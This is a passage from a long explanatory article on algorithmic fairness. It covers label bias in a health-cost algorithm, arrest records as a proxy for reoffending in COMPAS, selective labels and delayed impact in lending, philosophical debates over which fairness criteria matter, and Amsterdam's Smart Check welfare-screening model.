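The tool was well calibrated as a predictor of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

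The score was a poor measure of health. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients.

The two results fit together because the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance can't be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues point to problems with transport, work and child care, to distrust of doctors, and to how doctors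 treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of cost will understate how ill Black patients are.

To see how this affected enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real tool would probably produce a smaller increase, because the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have during the year, which no tool could know in advance.

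In a more realistic experiment, the researchers changed only the label, training three new models on the same inputs, again without race. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black share of top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
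| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models predicted each other's targets fairly well, and a developer could defend any of the labels. Yet the Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high under the last model as under the first, without any fairness constraint. Doctors' judgement changed the Black share much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

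The tool's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores, with 48,772 more active chronic conditions. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. According to the NYCLU, a civil liberties group, New York State officials asked UnitedHealth Group, which sells the tool as Impact Pro, to show that the tool does not discriminate. According to the AI Incident Database, they wanted the company's Optum business to stop using the tool or rebut the study. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that Obermeyer's team was working with the developer on a remedy. The 84% comes from a trial on the maker's own data, so it does not show how much the scores hospitals receive have changed.

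Relabelling worked here because the medical files already contained a better measure of health than cost was. Even that measure is imperfect, since patients who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

### Arrests as a record of crime

Courts have no better measure of reoffending than arrests. Chouldechova warned that nobody observes reoffending, the outcome of interest, and that the COMPAS findings could mislead if police catch one group's offenders more often than another's. Police miss many offenders for every type of crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) gives arrest rates of 58% for murder, 50% for assault, and 24% for rape and robbery. A tool trained on arrests will therefore tend to underestimate the risk of reoffending among sex offenders and people in cities where police make fewer arrests per crime.

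Racial bias in arrest data varies by type of crime. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) finds the strongest evidence of bias for drug offences. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that differences in policing matter much less. A developer could reduce the problem by predicting only violent offences, but *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that many tools still predict arrests for any new crime, including drug offences.

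A tool can satisfy equalized odds when measured against arrests but violate it when measured against actual reoffending. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, and police arrest all 400 in group A but only 200 in group B. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people police later arrest and 20% of everyone else, so it satisfies equalized odds on the arrest records. Suppose it also flags 20% of the 200 people in group B who reoffended without being arrested, perhaps because they live where police seldom patrol and resemble people who did not reoffend. The tool then flags 60% of the people who reoffended in group A but only 40% in group B.

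| | Group A (arrests and offences agree) | Group B, by arrests | Group B, by offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome occurred, flagged | 240 | 120 | 160 |
| Outcome occurred, not flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| No outcome, flagged | 120 | 160 | 120 |
| No outcome, not flagged | 480 | 640 | 480 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Measured against offences, the tool misses 60% of reoffenders in group B and 40% in group A. A different assumption about how many of the 200 it flagged would not make both error rates equal. If it had flagged 60% of them, the false negative rates would match, but it would wrongly flag 20% of the people in group A who did not reoffend and 7% of those in group B. Because the two groups reoffend equally often, equal error rates would require equal flag rates, and the tool flags 36% of group A and 28% of group B.

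Calibration is just as vulnerable to errors in the outcome data. If all reoffenders in group A are arrested but only half of those in group B are, a score of 0.3 that is perfectly calibrated for arrests means a 30% chance of reoffending in group A and a 60% chance in group B.

#### COMPAS with equal offending

A common defence of COMPAS is that its unequal error rates merely reflect unequal base rates. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by supposing that white defendants actually reoffended as often as Black defendants, and that police missed the difference. About 12 in every 100 white defendants would then have reoffended undetected. Nobody knows how many of them COMPAS flagged, but the number must lie between none and all of them, which puts bounds on the true error rates.

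Applied to ProPublica's counts, their formulas put the false positive rate for white defendants between 5% and 29%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. The false negative rate for white defendants would be between 37% and 60%, compared with 28% for Black defendants. So both gaps would remain even if the base rates were equal. At least one would be wider than in the arrest records, and both would be if COMPAS had flagged between about a quarter and a half of the hidden reoffenders.

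Anyone who defends COMPAS by pointing to base rates therefore also has to defend the accuracy of the arrest records. The calculation does not show that the records are wrong by that much. It assumes that police arrested no innocent people and missed no Black reoffenders. Fogliato and colleagues call these assumptions implausible simplifications, and they show how to drop the one about Black reoffenders.

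*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) tries to estimate actual offending by dividing a group's arrests for a crime by the arrest rate for that crime, so 30 arrests at a rate of 10% imply 300 offences. The arrest rates come from national surveys of crime victims and drug use, and the arrests from people with records in Harris County. The paper also warns that comparing defendants with the same number of past arrests can make a tool look less biased than it is, because the same record implies fewer offences where police arrest more readily. Surveys can correct the figures for a group, but they can't identify which individuals reoffended.

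Bad labels also distort estimates of how much fairness constraints reduce accuracy. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that if COMPAS is biased as a predictor of reoffending, a fairness constraint should not make it worse at predicting reoffending. The constraint may lower accuracy on arrests only because it removes an error. This is a fair objection to estimates calculated from arrests, but it holds only when the constraint moves scores closer to the true risk of reoffending. The invented tool above already meets equalized odds on arrests, so imposing that criterion would change nothing.

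### Outcomes recorded only for selected people

Lenders have a different problem, known as selective labels. A lender sees repayment only from people to whom it lent. Suppose it approves 500 of 1,000 applicants and 450 of them repay. An auditor checking equality of opportunity needs to know what share of the creditworthy applicants got a loan. That depends on how many of the 500 refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender's records don't show. If 50 would have repaid, the share is 450 of 500, or 90%. If 400 would have, it is 450 of 850, or 53%.

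Missing outcomes can also keep a mistaken model in place. Suppose a lender estimates from old records that applicants from one district have a 60% chance of repaying, although 90% of today's applicants would repay. If the lender requires an 82% chance, like the one in Hardt and colleagues' credit study, it refuses them all. It then collects no new repayment records from the district, so retraining the model can't correct the estimate.

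*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) proposes training tools to make good decisions instead of good predictions, and making those decisions partly at random. If the lender gave loans to 200 of these applicants by lottery, about 180 would repay, and the lender could train the next model on the results. A bank can write off the bad loans as the price of information. In a court, the same experiment would mean releasing some people whom a judge would otherwise detain, and any crimes they committed would harm other people.

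### When a fairness criterion harms the group it favours

A loan also changes the borrower's situation, and none of the group criteria take this into account. Kusner and Loftus's impacts test covers the later effects of a decision. In their example, a scholarship lets a single parent work fewer hours and study more, which raises the parent's grades and chances of getting into law school. A developer who checks only whether the scholarship algorithm predicts well would miss this effect.

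Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, used a simple model of lending to ask whether fairness criteria help the groups they are meant to protect. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For someone with a chance r of repaying, the average change is

75r − 150(1 − r),

which is positive when r is above two-thirds. The lender is stricter. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it breaks even at r = 80%. People with a chance between 67% and 80% would gain on average from a loan that the lender refuses to make, so there is room for a fairness criterion to help.

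There is a limit to this, however. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. The lender lends to the safest people first.

| Loans made | Chance of repayment for the last borrower | Average change in the group's credit score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40 | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60 | 40% | 0 |
| 70 | 40% | −6.0 |

A lender interested only in profit stops at 20 loans to the small group. Suppose it also lends to 70% of a much larger, better-off group, and a regulator imposes demographic parity. Adjusting its lending to the small group costs the lender less, so it moves close to 70 loans there. Defaults then lower the small group's average score, leaving the group worse off than under profit-only lending. Liu and colleagues call a fall in the average score "active harm" and a smaller gain than the unconstrained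 lender would have produced "relative harm". In this example, relative harm starts at about 43 loans.

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" proves that an unconstrained lender never causes active harm if it is stricter than the borrowers' own break-even point. Demographic parity and equality of opportunity can each cause improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the groups' sizes and scores. Equality of opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the lender already approves a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of the other group's.

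Liu and colleagues then ran the model on the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, for Black and white borrowers only. When the lender's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equality of opportunity did about as well for them as maximizing profit. When the loss was ten times the profit, the lender was so cautious that no criterion caused active harm.

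The gains and penalties of 75 and 150 points are assumptions, so the simulation shows that harm is possible, not that American lenders would cause it. The model covers a single round of lending, in which a refusal does not harm the applicant. Liu and colleagues also mention a more favourable result by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen, who proved that temporary demographic parity can lead to lasting equality in a model of the labour market.

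Errors in the data can also strengthen the case for fairness criteria. If a lender underestimates a group's ability to repay, it makes too few loans to that group, so a criterion that forces it to make more is less likely to result in too many.

Liu and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of maximising the disadvantaged group's average score subject to a limit on lost profit. In the invented group, 40 loans would give the highest average score. But for a lender with the four-to-one ratio, the second 20 loans would lose exactly what the first 20 earned, so a lender with a modest limit would make fewer than 40. The method also needs a reliable model of how loans affect people, because a wrong model would lead to a wrong policy.

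Equalizing decision rates across groups can also harm people immediately, not only through later defaults. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) considers screening for diabetes, which benefits patients whose risk is above about 1.5%. Screening everyone above that cut-off would cover 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To screen 85% of both groups, doctors would have to test white patients with a risk of only 1% and turn away Asian patients with a risk of 2%, leaving some people in each group worse off. Doctors could screen everyone who would benefit, so turning away those Asian patients would not free up tests that others need.

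### Choosing decisions by their effects

Kusner, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact*, extend counterfactual fairness from predictions to the consequences of decisions. A university, for example, controls whom it admits but only partly controls what its graduates earn, because employers also influence pay. Kusner and colleagues therefore choose the decisions that maximize total benefit while limiting how much anyone benefits because of their group.

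An example from an earlier version, *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2018), shows how the limit works. A housing agency can pay for one person to move to a neighbourhood with better transport. Over ten years, the move would add $150,000 to the income of a majority applicant, but only $100,000 to that of a minority applicant, who faces discrimination. An agency that maximises total income will always pick the majority applicant. The method adds the condition

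E[Y(g, z)] − E[Y(g′, z)] < τ,

where E means the expected value, z is the full list of decisions, g is the person's actual group and g′ is any other group. The left-hand side is the person's counterfactual privilege, the extra benefit that comes from belonging to group g. It is $50,000 if the majority applicant gets the subsidy and −$50,000 if the minority applicant does. With τ at $20,000, the agency must choose the minority applicant. The condition has no lower limit, because a lower limit would block help to people who are already at a disadvantage.

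The list z covers everyone's decisions because one person's subsidy can affect other people. If people leave a neighbourhood and property prices fall, those who stay are worse off.

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on 345 New York City high schools. They imagined the federal education department paying for calculus teachers at 25 of them to get more students to take college entrance exams. Students can sometimes take classes at a nearby school, so the model let each school benefit from teachers at neighbouring schools. Without the limit on privilege, 23 of the 25 teachers went to majority-white schools. With a tight limit, the teachers went to majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools that would benefit for reasons other than race.

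This demonstration is useful, but the effects are estimates from a fitted model, and no one actually hired the teachers. The model has no variable for family income, so some of the advantage it attributes to white schools may come from their students' families being richer. It also estimates how a school would respond if all its students were of another race, which is open to Kohler-Hausmann's objection to changing race while keeping everything else fixed. Kusner and colleagues offer a version that uses only facts race does not affect, and they argue that experiments could in principle supply the estimates it needs.

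### Feedback over many rounds

Deployed tools make decisions repeatedly, and each round can alter the data for the next. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) sorts these feedback loops by what the decision changes: the sample of people, the individual, the recorded features, the outcome, or the model itself. For example, the sample changes when a refused applicant never applies again, and the model changes when a lender retrains it only on its own borrowers.

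The best-known feedback loop is in policing. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the records show 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. If the police department sends its patrol wherever recorded crime is higher, the patrol will find new crimes only in the first district, and the gap in the records will grow every week.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran several prediction methods through such loops in a simulated Baltimore. One method maps the density of crime over a long period. Its racial gap in police presence changed more slowly than any other method's in half of the scenarios, and its gap between neighbourhoods did so in three-quarters of them. Slow change makes a system more predictable, but it doesn't mean the gap is small.

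Results from a single round of decisions may not hold over many rounds. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) cites a 2020 study by D'Amour and colleagues, in which one-step analyses failed to predict long-run behaviour even in a lending model with two groups and a fixed pool of applicants. This caution applies equally to the harmful and helpful cases that Liu and colleagues describe. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also considers missing outcomes, and points out that many methods for learning from partial records assume that current decisions do not affect future applicants.

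Other researchers build the later effects into training. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that estimate a decision rule's delayed effect from what later happened to people, then reward the model for good effects. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that lets the user cap the probability that it returns a rule with unfair long-term effects. Under mild assumptions and with enough data, the algorithm will find a fair rule if one exists. The data must include how people fared after earlier decisions, and a lender is much more likely to have that for its borrowers than for the people it turned away.

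## Which criterion matters morally

Accurate outcome records would not end the dispute over COMPAS, because when base rates differ, a court can't have both equal error rates and a score that means the same thing in every group. It has to decide which of them fairness requires. Several philosophers find this conflict less troubling than it looks, because they think some of the criteria have little to do with fairness.

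### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests the criteria on a predictor that seems perfectly fair. Each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. The coins are biased, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses this number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method can be expected to do as well.

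Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems don't apply, but the predictor still fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Of the eleven criteria Hedden lists, it satisfies only calibration within groups, which it can't fail because each score is the coin's real chance. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

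Hedden argues that even if payments depended on the predictions, nobody would be treated differently because of their room. This is his answer to the objection that a prediction about a coin harms nobody.

Hedden still accepts that failing a criterion can be evidence of unfairness, and does not claim that calibration is enough for fairness. The argument for calibration is that without it, a judge who sees a score has to know the defendant's race to work out the risk.

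Under this view, a court deciding on pretrial detention would check that each score corresponds to the same risk for Black and white defendants, and would not treat unequal error rates as a fault in themselves. If too many Black defendants were still in jail, the remedy might be a different threshold or criminal justice reform rather than a change to the predictor. Hedden compares this to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers, which a city can keep while cutting taxes for low earners. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, likewise treats fair prediction and fair allocation as separate problems.

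Hedden admits that the people who build these tools usually can't change taxes or bail law, and that there is sometimes good reason to modify a fair algorithm to reduce the harm it does. So Hedden may recommend the same change to a tool as someone who calls the tool unfair.

### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object in *People are not coins* that a coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas a defendant's score is based on what other people with similar records did. They argue that the two kinds of prediction differ morally, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people.

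Hedden has a partial answer. If we randomly sort the people scored by any calibrated predictor of reoffending into two rooms, the other criteria can fail depending on who ends up in which room, even though the rooms had no influence on anything. This version of the argument covers predictions learned from other people's records.

But random sorting is likely to produce large gaps only when the rooms are small. With thousands of people in each, the rooms would have nearly the same mix of risks, and the criteria would nearly hold. ProPublica's data covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, and chance can't explain error-rate gaps of 20 points in groups that large. Something must connect race to the inputs or the recorded outcomes, and the coin example can't show whether that connection is fair. Hedden concedes that race, unlike a room, is a basis of historical oppression and affects the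 features people have.

Benjamin Eva replied in 2022 with another criterion, base rate tracking, which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. The coin predictor meets this criterion because both rooms have an average score of 0.5 and a base rate of 50%.

Base rate tracking can detect an exaggerated difference between groups that sufficiency misses. Suppose that in one group of 100 people, 60 have a 60% risk and 40 have a 40% risk, while in a second group of 100, 40 have a 60% risk and 60 have a 40% risk. The base rates are 52% and 48%. A tool that reports 0.9 for every 60% risk and 0.1 for every 40% risk satisfies sufficiency, because each score corresponds to the same outcome rate in both groups. But the average scores are 0.58 and 0.42, so the tool turns a 4-point gap in base rates into a 16-point gap in average scores.

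Calibration within groups implies base rate tracking, because it makes each group's average score equal its base rate. Base rate tracking is weak on its own, because a court could shuffle the scores at random among the members of each group and still satisfy it.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that even calibration matters only in some settings. They define unfairness as a kind of discrimination, roughly treating people worse because of their group through a practice that leaves the group worse off. In one of their examples, a recommendation system's scores are not equally reliable for two groups, and this leaves one group worse off. In the other, a decision-maker uses scores with the same defect, but the decisions have equal error rates and neither group is worse off, so the defect is not unfair by their definition.

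Similarly, a judge who knows that a score overstates one group's risk by ten points can raise that group's cut-off by ten points and undo the harm. But few judges would know this, so a court has good reason to insist on calibration even if fairness does not always require it.

### What unequal error rates can show

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that differences in error rates between groups are evidence of unfairness. She argues that predictive parity mainly concerns what a judge should believe about a flagged person, whereas error rates are relevant to what the court should do. A court that detains people has to weigh jailing someone who would cause no trouble against releasing someone who would. The ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate suggests how the system weighs those two errors for each group.

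In ProPublica's figures, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%). It looks as if the system gave more weight to avoiding the release of dangerous defendants when they were Black, and to avoiding the jailing of harmless defendants when they were white.

The coins show how this evidence can mislead. The ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the predictor uses the same cut-off in both rooms and so gives the two errors the same relative weight. This doesn't refute Hellman, who treats an unequal ratio only as a sign of possible unfairness. A county with ProPublica's figures would have to find out why the ratios differ. If the tool lacked useful information about one group, the county could collect it. If the gap came entirely from applying one cut-off to accurate scores, Hellman's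 critics would say the tool needed no correction.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes further and argues that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. A group's false positive rate is an average over people with very different records, so it changes with the make-up of the group and does not give an individual innocent person's chance of being flagged. Suppose police start sending the invented court more people from group A, all arrested for trivial matters. The 500 extra defendants will all turn up, and the tool correctly leaves them unflagged. Group A's false positive rate falls from 20% (100 of 500) to 10% (100 of 1,000), even though the tool treats every defendant as it did before and the police now treat the group worse.

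A defender of equal error rates can reply that, whatever the cause, harmless members of one group suffer more from the court's mistakes. They do, but that is as much a reason to make wrongful detention rarer and less damaging for everyone as to change whom the tool flags.

Equalizing the rates also raises a moral problem. *What is “Fair”?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018) quotes Stanford researchers who imagined doing this by giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants. They said this would violate "the fundamental tenet of equal treatment".

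### One threshold, different risks

The coin predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are close to 0.5 and hard to call, while most cases in room A are clear. Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues use this point, known as infra-marginality, to argue against error-rate criteria. They argue that fairness concerns people at the margin, for whom the decision could go either way. By this standard, a court treats groups alike if the least risky person it detains is equally risky in each group. Error rates also depend on people far from the cut-off, so they differ whenever the groups' risks are spread differently.

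Suppose the coin labels are defendants' risks of missing a court date, and the court detains everyone above 0.5. To lower room B's false positive rate to room A's 30%, the court would have to release a quarter of the people in room B with a 60% risk. It could instead raise room A's rate to 40% by detaining, on average, slightly more than one extra person with a risk of only 12.5%. Neither change would make any prediction more accurate.

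Equalizing error rates can leave every group worse off, just as equal screening rates did in the diabetes example from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues. With a single cut-off at 1.5%, the risk above which screening helps, doctors miss 1.7% of white patients who have diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients who have it. They could bring both rates to 0.7% with a cut-off of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients, but they would then screen some white patients who don't benefit and leave out some Asian patients who would.

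Leaving race out of the model also harms both groups. A race-blind model estimates a risk of 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, but the real rate among such patients is close to 2%. Under that model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test and about 9% of white patients would have an unnecessary one.

The argument is strongest in medicine, where the same person receives the test's benefits and suffers its harms. In detention decisions, jail harms the defendant, while crime mostly harms other people. A high-risk defendant released to meet a fairness criterion is better off, so it is harder to claim that the criterion harms everyone in the group. The group might still be worse off overall if the victims mostly belong to it, but that has to be shown for each place. The argument also assumes that the estimated risks are right, which arrest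 data may not support.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that scarce resources change the problem, and give the example of a programme that pays for rides to court. In Boston, Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse than white residents, so their rides cost more. An agency that only wanted to maximise appearances would spend more of its money on white defendants. Offering rides at equal rates would lead to fewer appearances, but a policymaker might reasonably accept that loss to get some racial balance. The infra-marginality argument therefore favours weighing group outcomes openly against other goals, instead of letting an error-rate formula set the thresholds.

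### How a calibrated lender can discriminate

Hedden and Long both accept that calibration is too weak on its own, and redlining shows why. Suppose a lender has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants from two segregated districts. High-income applicants repay 90% of the time and low-income applicants 50%, whatever their race or district.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 | 900 |
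| White applicants | 900 | 100 |
| Share with a high income, in each race | 80% | 50% |
| Share who would repay, in each race | 82% | 70% |

The lender breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. If it looks at income, it lends to all high-income applicants, 530 of them Black and 770 white.

Suppose the lender deletes income from its data and scores people by district alone. Everyone in North gets 0.82 and everyone in South gets 0.70. The lender approves 900 white and 100 Black applicants. Its score is perfectly calibrated for both races, and it applies the same cut-off to everyone. But it turns away 450 Black applicants from South who had a 90% chance of repaying.

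The change shows up in error rates. Among people who would repay, the share who get a loan falls from 67% to 12% for Black applicants and rises from 86% to 91% for white applicants. Hellman's warning sign works well in this kind of case. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, dropping income also cuts the lender's profit by about 85%, which would look odd in its accounts because a lender interested only in money would have kept using income. An auditor who had the income data could also find the problem with multicalibration, because high-income applicants in South repay far more often than their scores imply.

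Hedden suggests that fairness may also require a predictor to be blind to group membership and its proxies. That would stop this lender from using the district, but blindness can conflict with calibration. Suppose the coins have no labels, and the predictor knows only that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. To be calibrated within each room, it has to take into account which room a coin is in. Here Hedden would be inclined to give up blindness.

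A more useful test is whether the lender ignored relevant facts that it had or could easily get. To apply this test to a pretrial detention tool, a court would have to examine the facts the developer left out as well as those it included. A tool that used a defendant's postcode but not their record of attending earlier hearings could pass a calibration check and still treat reliable defendants from some neighbourhoods badly.

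### Changing what happens around the decision

Some critics think choosing a criterion is the wrong task. Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that even a perfect risk tool, which would satisfy both calibration and equalized odds, would lead courts to jail a larger share of Black defendants, because discrimination has left more Black people in circumstances that lead to crime. In Green's view, the court would be punishing Black communities for an injustice they had suffered, while appearing fair.

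Green uses the term "formal fairness" for considering only the moment of decision. The alternative, substantive fairness, starts with two questions. Do the differences between groups in the data reflect a social hierarchy? Does the decision make that hierarchy worse? If both answers are no, the usual criteria are appropriate. Otherwise, reformers should reduce the group differences before people reach the decision, reduce the harm to people who receive an unfavorable decision, or do both.

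For pretrial detention, the first kind of reform includes better access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which Green cites as reducing crime. It also includes decriminalising conduct that lawmakers criminalised to subjugate minorities. The second kind would detain fewer people whatever their scores. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Courts could also respond to a high score with support instead of jail. Algorithms could still help, for example by finding people who need that support or speeding up the clearing of criminal records.

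This approach only partly escapes the impossibility results, although Green presents it as an escape. Equal base rates would remove the conflict between the criteria, but reducing the difference in risk could take decades. Replacing jail with support lowers the stakes, but the criteria still conflict. A support programme with too few places would still have to choose among people, and its mistakes would still affect some groups more than others. Green acknowledges that the approach doesn't provide a precise plan and leaves many conflicts of values unresolved.

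People who share Green's assumption that equality is about how people stand in relation to one another can also disagree about the tool itself. Zhang (2022) starts from that assumption and argues that where courts use pretrial risk tools, fairness requires lowering the scores of Black defendants. Zhang takes no position on whether courts should use the tools at all. Lowering the scores would break calibration and invite the Stanford researchers' objection about equal treatment.

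The practical answer to Green is that judges have to decide cases now. Issues in Science and Technology notes that American jails hold nearly half a million unconvicted people on any given day, and that judges' own reasoning is hidden and can be affected by irrelevant factors. Defenders of risk tools say that an imperfect tool is worth having if it improves on the current situation. They can point to New Jersey, where the jail population fell after the state adopted a risk tool and abandoned money bail, though the state made both changes together, so its experience doesn't show how much the tool contributed. Green replies that risk tools have not raised release rates as much as people expected, largely because judges respond to them in punitive and racially biased ways.

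### Is fairness a property of algorithms at all?

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that it makes little sense to call a classifier fair or unfair, and that only the whole system, including the judges, the rules, the appeals and the wider society, can be just or unjust. Narayanan, who co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, still regards unequal error rates as a meaningful diagnostic but opposes imposing any fairness metric as a constraint.

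Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, defendants could still have objected to being jailed for crimes they might commit, on the basis of scores they could hardly challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls such complaints non-comparative, because they concern what someone is owed regardless of how anyone else fares. The group criteria don't cover them, since each one only compares groups.

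The same tool can also have different effects depending on who uses it. Narayanan cites a study of Kentucky, where risk assessment benefited white defendants more than Black defendants, a disparity that an audit of the scores alone could not have predicted. Within any one county, white and Black defendants saw similar increases in release, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed urban areas.

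Narayanan thinks the choice of threshold deserves more attention than the choice of criterion. One well-known simulation found that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The simulation did not measure how much liberty a given reduction in crime is worth. To study that question, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that even short detention is so harmful that it is justified only for people with an extremely high risk of committing serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify such people. If they are right, courts should not detain anyone based on existing tools' scores, whichever fairness criterion the scores satisfy.

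On this view, a state reforming pretrial detention would debate the threshold in public, give defendants explanations and a real chance to appeal, and study what judges do with the scores. Narayanan doubts that officials can rank values in the abstract. He draws on a 1959 paper in which Charles Lindblom argued that administrators discover their priorities by comparing actual policies. Officials might not be able to say whether they prefer calibration or equal error rates, but could easily choose between two detention policies once they knew how many people each would jail and how much crime each would prevent.

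Seth Lazar and Jake Stone defend a middle position in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023). They hold that predictive models are subject to standards of justice separate from those for decisions, and that engineers are responsible for meeting them. But they don't want engineers to use models to impose their own idea of a just society.

The health-cost algorithm is a good reason to take that position seriously. Researchers found its fault with a statistical test and, in an experiment, reduced it by using a better label, without first having to redesign the hospital. The repair was possible because almost everyone agreed that the programme should help the sickest patients. No such agreement exists about whom a court may jail before trial, so Narayanan's argument is much stronger there.

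## What happened when fairness criteria were used in deployed systems

In 2019 Amsterdam began building a model to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city picked a group fairness criterion, tested the model against it, corrected the training data and then ran the model on real applicants. It also let journalists test the model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the statistics, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint from MIT Technology Review, focuses on the people involved.

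Amsterdam had reason to be careful because an algorithm had helped the Dutch government wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the cabinet resigned over it in 2021. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), city officials wanted to stop people from receiving too much and falling into debt when they had to pay it back, which was a milder aim than catching fraudsters.

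### The model and its criterion

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city planned to use a model called Smart Check for the first screening instead of a caseworker. It hoped to run fewer investigations and find errors in a higher share of them, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

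Smart Check scored applicants by adding up separate contributions from 15 facts, such as earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality, age and proxies such as postcodes. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether a caseworker would judge that an application had been worth investigating. The city admitted that this judgement was partly subjective.

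The city chose equal false positive share as its fairness criterion. This share is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group, whereas the false positive rate divides by only those whose applications did not deserve investigation. Officials reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so groups should bear that burden equally. They rejected a criterion equivalent to predictive parity because they thought it was about the model's efficiency and not its effect on vulnerable groups.

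Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version show how much depends on this choice:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
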